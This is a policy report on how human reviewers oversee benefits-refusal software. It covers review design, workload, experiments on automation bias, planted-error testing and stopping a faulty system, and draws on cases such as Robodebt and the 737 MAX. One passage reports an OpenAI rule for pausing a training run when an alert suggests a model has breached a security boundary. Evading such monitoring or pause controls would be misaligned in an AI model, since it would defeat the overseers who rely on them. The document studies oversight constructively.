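People tend to hold on to the first figure they see, an effect that psychologists call anchoring. A clerk who opens a file marked "refuse" will notice the evidence for refusing more readily than the evidence against. One remedy is to require the clerk to record a judgement before seeing the software's. The EDPS suggests this for tasks that are not urgent, partly because comparing the two judgements makes automation bias easier to detect. If a clerk usually answers "approve" at first but "refuse" after seeing the software's judgement, the clerk is probably deferring to the software.

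Having reviewers judge a case before they see the software's answer takes longer, and Sterz and colleagues note that people accept a system less when they must think about the case first. Reviewers who have committed to an answer may also defend it even when the software is right. The Dutch Data Protection Authority warns of this error, algorithmic aversion, in which people trust an accurate system too little.

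The agency also faces a practical problem, because its clerks review only recommended refusals and therefore know what the software recommended before they open the file. The Dutch Data Protection Authority suggests adding random cases that the algorithm did not select. But if the agency added 200 recommended approvals to the 2,000 refusals, a clerk who always guessed that the software had recommended refusal would still be right 91% of the time. An equal number of each would require 2,000 approvals and twice the staff.

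It would be better to hide the software's facts than its recommendation. The clerk would enter the claimant's identity details and income from the documents before seeing the ones the software used. A mismatch would then stand out regardless of which recommendation the clerk expected. This works for errors of fact, which make up many of the agency's errors. It helps less with discretionary questions, such as whether to excuse a missing document. For those, the clerk should write down a view before reading the software's reason. The 200 approvals are still worth adding because they remind clerks that "approve" is sometimes the right answer and also serve as part of the random check.

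After the clerk has entered the facts, the screen should show the recommendation, a reason in plain language and a confidence score. It should not show a risk score in red, because the Dutch Data Protection Authority says this can imply fraud where there is none. The EDPS cites an experiment in which simple explanations of wrong recommendations led clinicians to choose worse treatments, so the reason on the screen should point to a document that the clerk can check ("income of 2,900 a month, from the March tax record").

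### One reviewer or two

Article 14 bars deployers from acting on a remote biometric identification, such as a face matched on camera, until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for police, migration, border and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

The EDPS's May 2026 *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* goes much further. It is a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, not a legal test, and it recommends that more than one person independently oversee any decision with legal effects or a high impact on someone's rights. Refusing a benefit has a legal effect, so on a literal reading each of the 2,000 refusals would need two reviewers.

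The second clerk can work after the first or in parallel. In a sequential review, the second clerk reads the first clerk's decision and confirms or challenges it. This encourages reflection, but the second clerk may simply trust the first. In a parallel review, neither clerk knows what the other decided, so the second judgement is stronger evidence.

Suppose one clerk finds 60% of the wrong refusals, or 120 of the 200. If a second clerk works in parallel, and is as likely to find an error the first clerk missed as any other, the second will find 48 of the remaining 80, bringing the total to 168, or 84%. In practice the second clerk will probably add fewer than 48, because some errors are hard for anyone to see and the two will tend to miss the same files. They will also raise more mistaken objections to correct refusals. Since a second review doubles the work, the agency might do better to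 give one clerk more time or to fix the software. A parallel second review makes most sense for refusals with the worst consequences, such as those where the claimant is about to lose a home.

The agency should apply the second review to confirmed refusals as well as overrides. Many managers would review only overrides, since these cost money and look like exceptions. But if confirming a refusal takes one click and overriding it takes a colleague's signature, clerks will confirm more refusals. Sterz and colleagues similarly warn that a reviewer who must file a report after each override may let a doubtful output stand. In *Human review*, part of its audit toolkit, the ICO expects organisations to log every override with the reasons. The agency can do this without discouraging overrides if it requires the same short form for confirmations and overrides.

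### When people disagree

When two reviewers disagree, the EDPS checklist recommends a documented tie-breaker, with escalation to senior management where necessary. The simplest tie-breaker is a third clerk who reads the file without knowing who decided what. Letting the claimant win any tie would be faster and would prevent more wrong refusals, but it would also lead to some wrong payments. This rule is defensible where a refusal could do severe harm, since two trained people have read the file and could not agree to refuse the claim.

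The checklist also recommends escalation when a person disagrees with a system that reports high confidence. Agencies should be wary of this, because a clerk who needs approval to contradict high-confidence outputs cannot independently override the high-confidence errors, which no other control will catch. A senior colleague could instead review these cases afterwards to learn from them, while the clerk's decision stands.

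A clerk may also suspect a fault that affects many cases. In the Dutch consultation, organisations asked what steps reviewers can take when they doubt the algorithm, according to PPC Land. Overriding one file does not correct the same fault in files that colleagues are reviewing. The clerk needs a named person to report the fault to. The EDPS recommends that operators also have the authority to pause the whole system when they suspect a systemic problem, although this power creates its own difficulties.

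### How many reviewers the agency needs

At 15 minutes a case, 2,000 refusals take 500 hours a month. A full-time clerk has perhaps 120 hours a month for reviewing, after leave, training, meetings and breaks, so the agency needs about 4.2 reviewers. (At 20 minutes a case, as assumed earlier, it would need 5.6, so it should time some real reviews before it fixes the budget.)

Now suppose that the agency has only two reviewers. They have 240 hours between them, or 7.2 minutes a case. A proper review might consist of these steps:

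| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| Read the claim and the claimant's letters | 4 |
| Check that each record belongs to the claimant, and compare the income with payslips | 4 |
| Look for missing documents, and message the claimant if necessary | 3 |
| Compare the findings with the software's recommendation | 2 |
| Decide and write down the reason | 2 |
| Total | 15 |

The clerk will still do the last two steps, because a case cannot be closed without opening the recommendation and recording a decision. Those steps take four minutes, which leaves 3.2 minutes for the other 11 minutes of work. That is not enough even to read the claim properly. The clerk will skip comparing the claim with payslips and searching for missing documents, and so will have no real chance of finding a mistaken identity or a misfiled letter. The records will still look fine, because every case will have a reviewer's name,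 a decision and a reason.

If the two reviewers spent 15 minutes on each case, they would finish 960 cases a month and leave 1,040. Under the gate rule, those claimants would wait, and the backlog would grow by another 1,040 the following month. The delay would be unpleasant, but managers would see the shortage of reviewer time, which would be hidden if the reviewers cleared every case at 7.2 minutes each.

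Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, observed how people respond to a more extreme shortage of time. They gave small groups of psychologists and computer scientists 20 minutes to check an AI system's grading of two exercises with 41 student answers each, or about 15 seconds an answer. Many participants tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They felt better about concentrating on borderline cases or on the AI's known weaknesses. The workshop did not test accuracy, but it suggests that reviewers without enough time will find their own shortcuts. An agency that cannot provide a full review should choose the shortcuts itself and disclose them.

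### Workload, pressure and reprisals

The EDPS checklist includes a maximum workload for each shift. At six hours of reviewing a day and 15 minutes a case, the agency's limit would be 24 cases. The checklist also recommends that operators do no other tasks while overseeing, rotate between tasks to avoid habituation, and get "cool-down" periods after high-stakes or distressing decisions.

Managers can easily turn a maximum into a target. In Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2016 to 2019, software compared tax records with the income that welfare recipients had reported, and often issued debt notices when the two differed. Staff were formally responsible for checking the notices, but according to the EDPS, performance targets rewarded the number of notices rather than their accuracy, and many employees processed them without a proper review. The staff had the power and knowledge to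 stop a wrong debt, so the missing condition was fitting intentions, a problem management had created through its targets.

An organisation can distort reviewers' intentions without setting a numerical target. The Dutch Data Protection Authority imagines an intermediary that tells its claims assessors not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. At the agency, reviewers should not report to a manager whose budget benefits from refusals. The ICO expects reviewers to be independent, to have enough influence to affect senior decisions, and to have reporting lines that reflect this.

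Protection from reprisal matters most when the reviewer turns out to be wrong. The EDPS reports that local managers in some Polish job centres discouraged or even banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from above. Clerks can blame the software if they confirm a wrong refusal, but overriding a correct one is a visible mistake that can be traced to them. A cautious clerk will therefore confirm refusals unless the agency treats both mistakes alike. The checklist's explicit protection from reprisal covers the power to pause the system, and the agency should extend it to individual overrides.

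This protection cannot be absolute, because a few reviewers will be careless or prejudiced. The ICO expects organisations to be able to re-review and overturn a "rogue" reviewer's decisions. The agency can protect honest mistakes and still investigate a pattern, such as a clerk overriding refusals only for claimants from one neighbourhood.

### When a system needs too many overrides

The EDPS warns that a system which often needs human intervention to work properly or avoid harm has a design problem, and should not go into production until the organisation has dealt with the risks. It gives no number for how often is too often. At the agency, one recommended refusal in ten is wrong, and each wrong refusal could leave someone without money for food. By any sensible reading, that is too many errors for the agency to rely on its clerks to correct them instead of fixing the system.

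The agency should therefore look for causes before it relies on reviewers. If 90 of the 200 errors come from matching claimants by name alone, the supplier can add the date of birth and remove most of those 90, including some that a tired clerk would have missed. The reviewers' workload would not fall, because they would still have to read all the refusals to find the remaining errors, which would be rarer and probably harder to spot. The agency should also revise its instructions and training whenever the software changes, because clerks may otherwise keep looking for a fault that no longer exists.

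### A sample override instruction

The following instruction assumes that the agency has fixed the obvious faults and employs five reviewers, who together have 600 hours a month. They need 500 hours for the refusals and 50 for the 200 approvals mixed in with them. The remaining 50 hours allow a second review of the 200 most serious refusals. This leaves no spare hours if a reviewer is ill for a long time, so the agency should train at least one more clerk as cover.

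1. Any trained member of the review team may override a recommended refusal, in full or in part, without a manager's permission. Reviewers may not handle the claims of people they know.
2. No refusal takes effect until a reviewer has confirmed it. The reviewer decides within five working days of the recommendation, or within 15 if the claimant needs to send a document. If the deadline passes, the claim goes to the team leader and the refusal remains on hold.
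3. Before opening the recommendation, the reviewer enters the claimant's identity details and income from the documents in the file, and notes a view on any question that needs judgement.
4. The reviewer overrides the refusal if a record belongs to another person or is wrong or out of date; if a supposedly missing document is in the file, or the claimant had a good reason for not sending it; if the software has misapplied a rule; or if the rules leave room for judgement and the claimant's circumstances justify payment. A reviewer who has doubts but cannot name a ground asks a colleague to read the file.
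5. If a refusal could cost the claimant a home or leave the household without any income, a second reviewer examines the file before the refusal goes out, without seeing the first reviewer's decision. If the two disagree, a third reviewer decides within two working days.
6. For every decision, whether it confirms or overrides the recommendation, the reviewer records the ground, the document relied on and a reason of one or two sentences. The system adds the reviewer's name and the time.
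7. A reviewer who sees the same fault in three files within a week reports it to the system's manager, who replies by the end of the next working day. Reviewers may report a serious fault after a single file.
8. Reviewers handle at most 24 cases a day and have no minimum. The agency does not penalise anyone for the number of overrides they make or for an honest override that proves wrong. It may re-examine a reviewer's decisions if there is evidence of bad faith or repeated carelessness.

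## Testing whether human review catches errors

Nobody can tell from reading the agency's override instruction how many wrong refusals the reviewers will find, even if the instruction looks sound. The agency has to measure that, and the override rate already in its records is a poor guide.

### Why the override rate misleads

Suppose two offices of the invented agency each review 2,000 recommended refusals a month, of which 200 are wrong. Office A overrides 40 of the 2,000 recommendations and Office B overrides 200. When experts reread the files, they find that each office was right in only 30 of its overrides. A manager who looked only at the rates might wrongly conclude that Office B's reviewers had found every error, because their override rate was 10%, the same as the software's error rate.

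| | No review | Office A | Office B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 0% | 2% | 10% |
| Wrong refusals corrected | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| Right refusals changed to wrong approvals | 0 | 10 | 170 |
| Catch rate | 0% | 15% | 15% |
| Wrongful override rate | 0% | 0.6% | 9.4% |
| Wrong outcomes after review | 200 | 180 | 340 |

The catch rate is the share of the system's wrong outputs that reviewers correct, which is 30 of 200 in both offices. The wrongful override rate is the share of its correct outputs that reviewers change to wrong ones, which is 10 of 1,800 in Office A and 170 of 1,800 in Office B. Office B ends the month with 340 wrong outcomes, more than the 200 it would have had without review.

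Correct refusals outnumber wrong ones by nine to one, so even a small wrongful override rate can cancel out the benefit of a respectable catch rate. Raising the catch rate by one percentage point corrects two more wrong refusals, while raising the wrongful override rate by one point overturns 18 more correct ones.

Adding up wrong outcomes treats a wrong payment as equal to a wrong refusal, but a wrong refusal is usually worse. Both offices leave 170 people wrongly refused, and Office B also pays 170 people who are not entitled. If a wrong refusal is more than about 5.7 times as bad as a wrong payment (170 divided by 30), Office B's review is still better than none. Office A's review is better than Office B's whatever the ratio.

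### Recent experiments with wrong advice

Experimenters can measure both rates because they know which advice is wrong. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) gave 359 people seven short puzzles, each with a tempting wrong answer. About two-thirds of them could consult a chatbot. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong one to others, with a short explanation each time.

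People who consulted the chatbot overrode it 20.2% of the time when it was wrong and 7.3% of the time when it was right. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the puzzles right. Access to it raised accuracy to 71.0% when its answer was right but lowered accuracy to 31.5% when its answer was wrong. Access also raised people's confidence by 11.7 percentage points, even though about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

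Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny. The 20.2% figure probably overstates it, because more than half of the unaided answers were also wrong, so some people who followed the chatbot would have made the same mistake without it. The fall in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is better evidence that the wrong advice did harm.

In another of their experiments, with 450 people, Shaw and Nave paid one group 20 cents for each right answer, with a chance of winning more, and told them immediately whether they had been right. That group overrode 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the control group, but only 7.8% of the right advice, compared with 12.4%. So people became better at telling good advice from bad, rather than just more suspicious. Because the group received both money and feedback, their effects can't be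 separated. Feedback is harder for a benefits office to supply, because a clerk who confirms a wrong refusal may never hear about it unless the claimant appeals.

Shaw and Nave tested a 30-second time limit on another 485 people. The limit made answers less accurate but did not reliably change how well people distinguished good advice from bad. The agency's clerks still need their 15 minutes, but extra time may not make them less deferential.

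Reviewers who are unsure should say so, and the agency instructs them to ask a colleague. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026) reports that wrong AI advice makes people less willing to admit they don't know, even when they have an incentive to be accurate. The AI in that study was designed to be almost always wrong, so the effect might be weaker or stronger with a system that is usually right.

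### The Joint Research Centre's hiring and lending experiment

Human review can also fail for reasons other than too much trust. The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment with professionals, described by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The researchers first had 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany do timed sums and play a game in which they could choose how much of a loan to repay. They then trained software to predict who would perform well. One version included gender and nationality as inputs, and it favoured men strongly and Germans slightly. A "fair" version left those two inputs out.

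Next, 1,411 professionals from human resources and banking each saw 12 pairs of these applicants and chose one from every pair. Some chose alone, some had the fair version's recommendations and some had the biased version's. The researchers warned the group with the biased version that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate. They also paid all the professionals according to how well an applicant they had chosen had performed, so everyone had a reason to take good advice.

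The professionals followed the fair version no more often than the biased one, and followed neither very often. Even when the software graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Most would have earned more by always following the software.

Even so, the software affected the results. Professionals who chose without it somewhat favoured women. The fair version removed that preference, and the biased version reversed it in favour of men. A recommendation that has little effect on any one choice can still shift the average over thousands of choices.

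Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they observed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, and that people overrode the fair version of the software partly to suit their own preferences. People overrode the software roughly 45% of the time even when it strongly favoured one option, a rate that on its own would have made the oversight look vigorous. The software's accuracy may be overstated, because the researchers had too little data to set some aside for a separate test. The task, choosing which stranger is better at sums, also differs from reviewing a benefits file.

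In a hiring experiment at the University of Washington, participants chose three of five candidates to interview, first without AI and then with neutral, moderately biased or severely biased AI suggestions. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that their choices mirrored the bias in the suggestions.

### Clinicians reading knee scans

Review worked much better in a 2023 study of 40 clinicians who looked for torn knee ligaments, which BrainFacts summarises in *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work*. Each clinician read the same 200 scans twice, two weeks apart, once with an AI diagnosis on the screen and once without. The researchers randomised which came first. Beside each diagnosis, the screen showed how accurate the AI had been on scans with similar scores. The researchers had also shown the clinicians some of the AI's mistakes and warned them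 not to rely on it completely.

The AI raised the clinicians' accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%. It was right about 91% of the time on its own, so the clinicians and the AI did better together than either did alone. When the AI was wrong, the clinicians still gave the right diagnosis in about 67% of readings, which is their catch rate. When it was right, they gave a wrong diagnosis in under 1% of readings.

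The clinicians still showed automation bias. On the scans the AI got wrong, they were right in about 77% of readings without its help and about 67% with it. In 132 of the 290 errors that remained with the AI's help, a clinician had switched from a correct diagnosis to the AI's wrong one. All 20 clinicians the researchers interviewed denied that the AI had misled them, so asking reviewers whether they defer to the software is not a useful test.

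The table below applies the rates from these experiments to the agency's 2,000 refusals, which would leave 200 wrong outcomes without review.

| Reviewers | Catch rate | Wrongful override rate | Wrong outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzle-solvers in the control group | 20.0% | 12.4% | 383 |
| Puzzle-solvers with pay and feedback | 42.3% | 7.8% | 256 |
| Clinicians reading knee scans | 67% | 0.7% | 78 |

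These are not forecasts, because the chatbot in the puzzle experiments was wrong about half the time, and people might override less freely if it were right nine times in ten. But even the puzzle-solvers who caught twice as many errors rejected so much good advice that the agency would have been better off with no review.

### Earlier experiments

Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, inexperienced radiologists rated about 80% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists did better with wrong suggestions, but their accuracy still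 fell from 82.3% to 45.5%, so they missed more than half of the planted errors.

Simple explanations can make wrong advice more harmful. *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (Jacobs and colleagues, 2021) found this effect among 220 clinicians who chose antidepressants for hypothetical patients. The software's recommendations did not significantly improve their choices overall. In a randomised study, JAMA's *Measuring the impact of AI in the diagnosis of hospitalized patients* (2023) found that biased AI models lowered clinicians' accuracy. Common explanations, which highlighted the part of an image that led to a prediction, did not undo the harm.

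Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined the results of over a hundred studies. As Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) recount in *Humanwashing*, people and AI together did worse on average than whichever of the two was better alone. Pairing them worsened results in tasks that involved making a decision and improved results in tasks that involved creating something. It also helped when the people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better. The EDPS accordingly lists the belief that combined systems work better as a common wrong assumption about oversight.

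An average over a hundred studies does not show whether human review helps in a particular case. The AI that read knee scans was more accurate than the average clinician, and the clinicians still improved on it. Comparing human and software together with the better of the two alone may also be a stricter test than an agency needs. An agency that has already decided to use the software needs to know whether review improves on the software alone.

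### What happens in real offices

Field evidence is thinner because real offices seldom know which outputs were wrong. In Poland, job centre clerks rejected just under 1 in 100 of the computer's profiles, but nobody established which profiles were wrong, so the share of errors they caught is unknown. AlgorithmWatch reports that the state audit office found the profiling ineffective and potentially discriminatory. The scoring rules treated women differently from men. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to end up in the group that received little help.

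Individual overrides were a poor remedy for that, since clerks saw one file at a time. The government also kept the scoring rules secret, according to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, and HIIG, a Berlin research institute, adds that the rules made it difficult to change a person's category. The low override rate therefore partly reflects how the system worked, and partly how willing the clerks were to use their judgement.

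The Polish rate may also leave out some corrections. AlgorithmWatch says clerks sometimes adjusted decisions to meet the unemployed person's expectations. A clerk could presumably have changed the profile without recording an override by picking a different listed answer in the interview.

Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured this more directly in American bail courts. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, they studied judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation on whether to release a defendant before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these overrides were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. The researchers had to estimate part of the result because they couldn't observe how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

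Overrides helped in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where hotline staff use a risk score when deciding whether to investigate a report of child abuse or neglect. A technical fault caused the software to display wrong scores in some cases, which accidentally tested whether staff would catch the errors. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) found that staff were less likely to follow the recommendation when the displayed score was wrong, even when an override needed a supervisor's approval.

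### Why the results differ

Whether reviewers could notice an error without the software explains much of the variation. The knee clinicians read scans correctly 87% of the time unaided, while the puzzle-solvers got fewer than half of the puzzles right. Hotline staff in Allegheny County could compare the score with the caller's account, but a bail judge could compare the algorithm's prediction only with another prediction. This fits the earlier point that the agency's clerks can check for errors of fact but cannot check forecasts.

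Cues about the software's reliability also matter. The knee clinicians could see when the AI was less reliable, whereas the radiologists had just watched it get ten mammograms right in a row. This should concern the agency, because its software is right nine times in ten, so a clerk will often see ten correct refusals in a row.

The reviewers' own aims explain some of the rest. In the Joint Research Centre's interviews, the professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and were unwilling to challenge its guidelines, a concern that does not arise with a puzzle. They also asked for clearer guidance on when to override.

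Laboratory studies mostly leave out reviewers' working conditions. *How Context Matters*, a study of the Polish caseworkers, argues that earlier research concentrated on reviewers' mental limits and neglected their circumstances. It identifies factors that shape oversight related to policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. An experiment in a quiet room with no supervisor and no queue therefore cannot measure the agency's own catch rate. To measure that, the agency has to run a test with its own clerks, files and software.

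### Planting errors in the queue

In a planted-error test, the agency adds made-up cases with wrong recommendations to the clerks' normal work and counts how many the clerks correct. Suppose it plants 50 wrong refusals over a month and the clerks override 10. The measured catch rate is 20%, but in a sample this small the result could be partly luck. The Wilson score method, a standard way to express that uncertainty, gives a 95% interval of roughly 11% to 33%.

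| Planted errors caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 10 | 10% | 2% to 40% |
| 4 of 10 | 40% | 17% to 69% |
| 10 of 50 | 20% | 11% to 33% |
| 40 of 200 | 20% | 15% to 26% |

Quadrupling the number of planted cases roughly halves the width of the interval. The first two rows show why a test of this size cannot rank individual reviewers. If each of the agency's five clerks gets 10 planted errors, a clerk who catches four may be no better than a clerk who catches one. The intervals are also accurate only if each catch is independent of the others. If one clerk makes most of the catches, the true uncertainty is greater.

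The planted errors should resemble the errors the agency has found, in about the same proportions: another person's income record, a letter filed under the wrong heading, a misapplied rule. If they are too obvious, the agency will overestimate its reviewers. They should also be unannounced and spread thinly among real cases. Fifty planted errors among 2,000 real refusals raise the share of wrong recommendations from 10% to about 12%, which clerks are unlikely to notice. An announced test mostly measures how people perform when they expect a problem. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that almost 30% of people in a Volvo experiment let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road.

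Planting errors measures the catch rate but not the wrongful override rate. The agency could also plant correct refusals, but it would need a lot of them. Even if clerks overrode none of 50 planted correct refusals, the true rate could still be around 6%, which would mean more than 100 wrong approvals a month. Having an experienced official reread every real override would take less work, since there might be only 40 of them.

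A planted-error test also covers only the faults that somebody thought to plant. To find the others, the official can read a random sample of the refusals that clerks confirmed, without knowing what the clerks or the software decided. If Office A confirmed 1,960 refusals and the official finds 17 errors in a sample of 200, the office probably missed about 167 errors in total. It correctly overrode 30 other refusals, so it probably caught about 15% of the errors. A larger sample would give a more precise figure, but the official will miss some errors too.

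Both methods need a right answer to compare with the clerk's. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that automation bias is hard to prove because for many decisions nobody can identify the true, unbiased outcome. Whether a claimant had a good reason to miss an appointment may be such a decision. The agency could ask three experienced officials to judge such a file separately, and plant it only if they all agree.

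### Keeping planted cases away from real claimants

The agency should never alter a live claim to create a test. A clerk who missed the planted error would refuse a real person's claim, and the agency might not reverse the refusal in time. Test cases should use invented claimants, or closed files with identifying details removed. Each one needs a hidden marker that stops the system from sending a letter, making a payment or passing the result to another department. If a clerk asks an invented claimant for a document, the request should go to the test team, who can answer it.

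The hidden marker also lets the agency exclude planted cases from its statistics and from any data it uses to retrain the software. Otherwise, the software could learn from deliberately wrong refusals.

Planted cases can also harm claimants by taking up reviewers' time. At 15 minutes each, 50 files take 12.5 hours, and the five reviewers' 600 hours are already fully booked. The agency could leave out 50 of the 200 approvals it mixes into the queue that month, since those take the same time. If the official who re-reads confirmed refusals finds a real error, the agency must correct it and pay the claimant, not just record it in the results.

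The agency should tell clerks that it plants cases, but not which ones, and use the results to judge the arrangement rather than individual clerks. Clerks who fear punishment for a miss might start overriding anything that looks odd, and the agency would then have Office B's problem.

### When a result should lead to redesign

The agency should set its minimum catch rate before the test, so that nobody can lower it after seeing the result. If it justified the software by promising that reviewers would catch half of the errors, 10 catches out of 50 clearly falls short, because the top of the interval is 33%. If the clerks had caught 20, the interval would run from about 28% to 54%, and the agency would need to plant more cases to tell whether they met the minimum.

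A second reason for redesign is that wrongful overrides do more harm than correct ones do good, using the agency's chosen ratio to weigh wrong payments against wrong refusals. A third is that reviewers have a blind spot for one type of error. For example, if clerks miss all ten planted cases of mistaken identity, they probably catch fewer than 28% of such errors, however well they do at spotting missing documents.

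Before it changes anything, the agency should find out why reviewers miss the errors. It can test its clerks with and without the automated recommendation, a design already used in medicine. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) had nine radiologists read 20 brain scans with and without AI, at least four weeks apart. If the clerks find 60% of planted errors without the recommendation and 20% with it, they are deferring to it, and the agency should hide it for longer or present it differently. If they find 20% both times, the evidence is probably missing from the file or too hard to find, and changing the recommendation screen will not help.

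One remedy for deference is to withhold the advice most likely to mislead. The researchers in the knee study estimated that this would have cut automation bias by 41.7%, though they calculated the figure from existing diagnoses and did not test the method on clinicians. Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026), in *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, explored a similar method for medical software that is less accurate for some groups of patients. Withholding advice would help less with the agency's high-confidence misidentifications.

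Another remedy is feedback, which planted cases make possible. The system can show a clerk whether the decision was right as soon as the clerk closes a planted file, much as Shaw and Nave did with their puzzles. Clerks may then learn to recognise the planted files, so the agency should withhold feedback on some of them and use those for measurement. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, also recommend giving decision-makers data on their own performance and biases, and guidelines on when to override.

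Warnings are probably the weakest remedy. In a hiring study that BrainFacts describes, rating candidates on several factors instead of giving one overall score helped, but reminding people that they were responsible for the final decision did not. Laux and Ruschemeier also object that the AI Act requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, even though providers do not control the reviewer's motivation or workplace.

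After any redesign, the agency should run the test again with new planted cases. Until then, clerks should decide the affected kinds of claim without the software's recommendation, because at a catch rate of 20%, 160 people a month are still wrongly refused. If the second test also fails, the agency should stop counting human review as a safeguard. It would then have to show that the software is accurate enough to refuse claims without that safeguard, which it could not do with one refusal in ten wrong.

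## Stopping a whole system and carrying on without it

Overriding single cases stops working when a fault produces errors faster than reviewers can correct them. Suppose the tax authority changes the format of its records, and the invented agency's software starts misreading some people's annual income as monthly. The refusals it recommends rise from 2,000 a month to 2,800, and the wrong ones rise from 200 to 1,000. Reviewing them all would take 700 hours a month, and the five reviewers have 600 between them. Even if they kept up, they would let 800 wrong refusals through every month if they caught only 20% of the errors. The agency has to halt the software and decide claims some other way.

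### An override that came too late

The Boeing 737 MAX had software called MCAS that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the plane was pitched up too steeply. It relied on one sensor at a time. On a Lion Air flight from Jakarta in October 2018, the sensor was wrong, and MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the plane crashed, killing all 189 people aboard. Pilots could disable MCAS with two cockpit switches. A different crew had done so on the same aircraft the day before and landed safely. But Boeing had left MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and the crew of the flight that crashed had to work out what was happening while several alarms sounded.

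Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react to such a fault in about four seconds. A US congressional committee reported in 2020 that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

After the crash, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, let the 737 MAX keep flying and told pilots how to use the switches. It was relying on pilots to override the system each time the fault occurred, although it estimated that December that the fault could cause up to 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed it. In March 2019 the fault occurred on an Ethiopian Airlines flight. The crew used the switches in under a minute, but by then the plane was flying too fast for them to turn the wheel that adjusts the tail by hand. They restored the electric power, MCAS pushed the nose down again, and the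 plane crashed, killing 157 people. Regulators around the world grounded the 737 MAX within days, and the FAA did not let it fly again for 20 months.

The Ethiopian crew had the authority to switch the automation off and did, but they had no manual control that worked under the load. An agency that halted its software with only five trained caseworkers would have the same problem, though it would unfold over weeks.

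### What triggers a stop, and who may order it

An agency should write down its triggers in advance, because a manager in the middle of an incident will be tempted to wait for more evidence. The simplest trigger is a daily count of the refusals the software recommends. The agency's software handles about 1,000 claims each working day and normally recommends refusing about 100. If claims were independent of one another, the count would exceed 130 by chance on roughly one day in a thousand. The misread incomes would raise it to about 140, so a limit of 130 would probably catch the fault on its first day. Real claims come in clusters, for example after a factory closes, so the agency should expect some false alarms.

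A count of refusals misses faults that change who is refused but not how many. To catch those, the agency depends on its reviewers, who already report any fault they see in three files within a week. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes a useful rule for deciding what to do while the cause is still unclear, which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, adopted in August 2026. When an alert suggests that a model has probably violated a critical security boundary, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The agency could allow itself until the end of the day, but it should also stop the system unless it can establish that the report is false.

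At the agency, the harm a pause causes depends on which decisions it covers. Pausing refusals for a day delays about 100 claims, which are waiting for a reviewer anyway. Pausing approvals for a day delays payments to about 900 people. The agency could reasonably let any reviewer pause refusals but require a duty manager's decision to pause approvals. Someone with that power must be reachable whenever the software is running, and should not be the person whose targets depend on clearing claims. Article 14 of the AI Act requires a stop function, but it is of little use if staff are unsure whether they are allowed to use it.

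The stop has to take effect before the system's errors cause harm. If the agency posts its letters at 5 p.m. and sends its payments overnight, a stop ordered at 4 p.m. can take half an hour and still prevent that day's errors from reaching anyone. Noticing the fault and deciding to act will usually take much longer than carrying out the order, as they did in the cockpit.

### The safe state, and the decisions already made

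When benefits software stops, the agency has to decide what happens to claimants. Simply switching it off could leave people with no money at all. It is safer to keep paying existing benefits, put refusals on hold and suspend automatic penalties.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions had to choose a safe state in November 2026, when it shut down its online services because of a cyber-attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Welfare and Pension Services Taken Offline Following Cyber Incident* reports that regular payments continued but people could not make new claims. In its notice, *Temporary disruption to some DWP online services*, the department offered telephone help in urgent cases, said it could backdate new claims where appropriate, and promised not to sanction anyone who missed an appointment or failed to report a change because of the attack.

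These were sensible choices, and one depended on earlier preparation. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Promises Funds Will Be 'Paid as Normal' After Cyber Attack*, the department clears payments several days in advance, which gave it some time. But a backdated payment does not help claimants buy food while they wait for it. Claimants also could not be sure how the promise applied to them. Jacob Dwight, 21, could not log in to explain a missed meeting and feared losing a quarter of his income.

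Stopping the software also does not correct decisions it has already made. If the misread incomes went unnoticed for ten working days, the software would have recommended about 1,400 refusals, 500 of them wrong. The agency should hold the refusals it has not sent and reopen the rest without waiting for complaints, starting with households that have no other income. Deciding all 1,400 again by hand, at 20 minutes each, would take about 467 hours. The agency can leave that period's approvals alone unless the fault affected them too, since reopening them would take time away from people waiting for money.

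### Deciding 20,000 claims without the software

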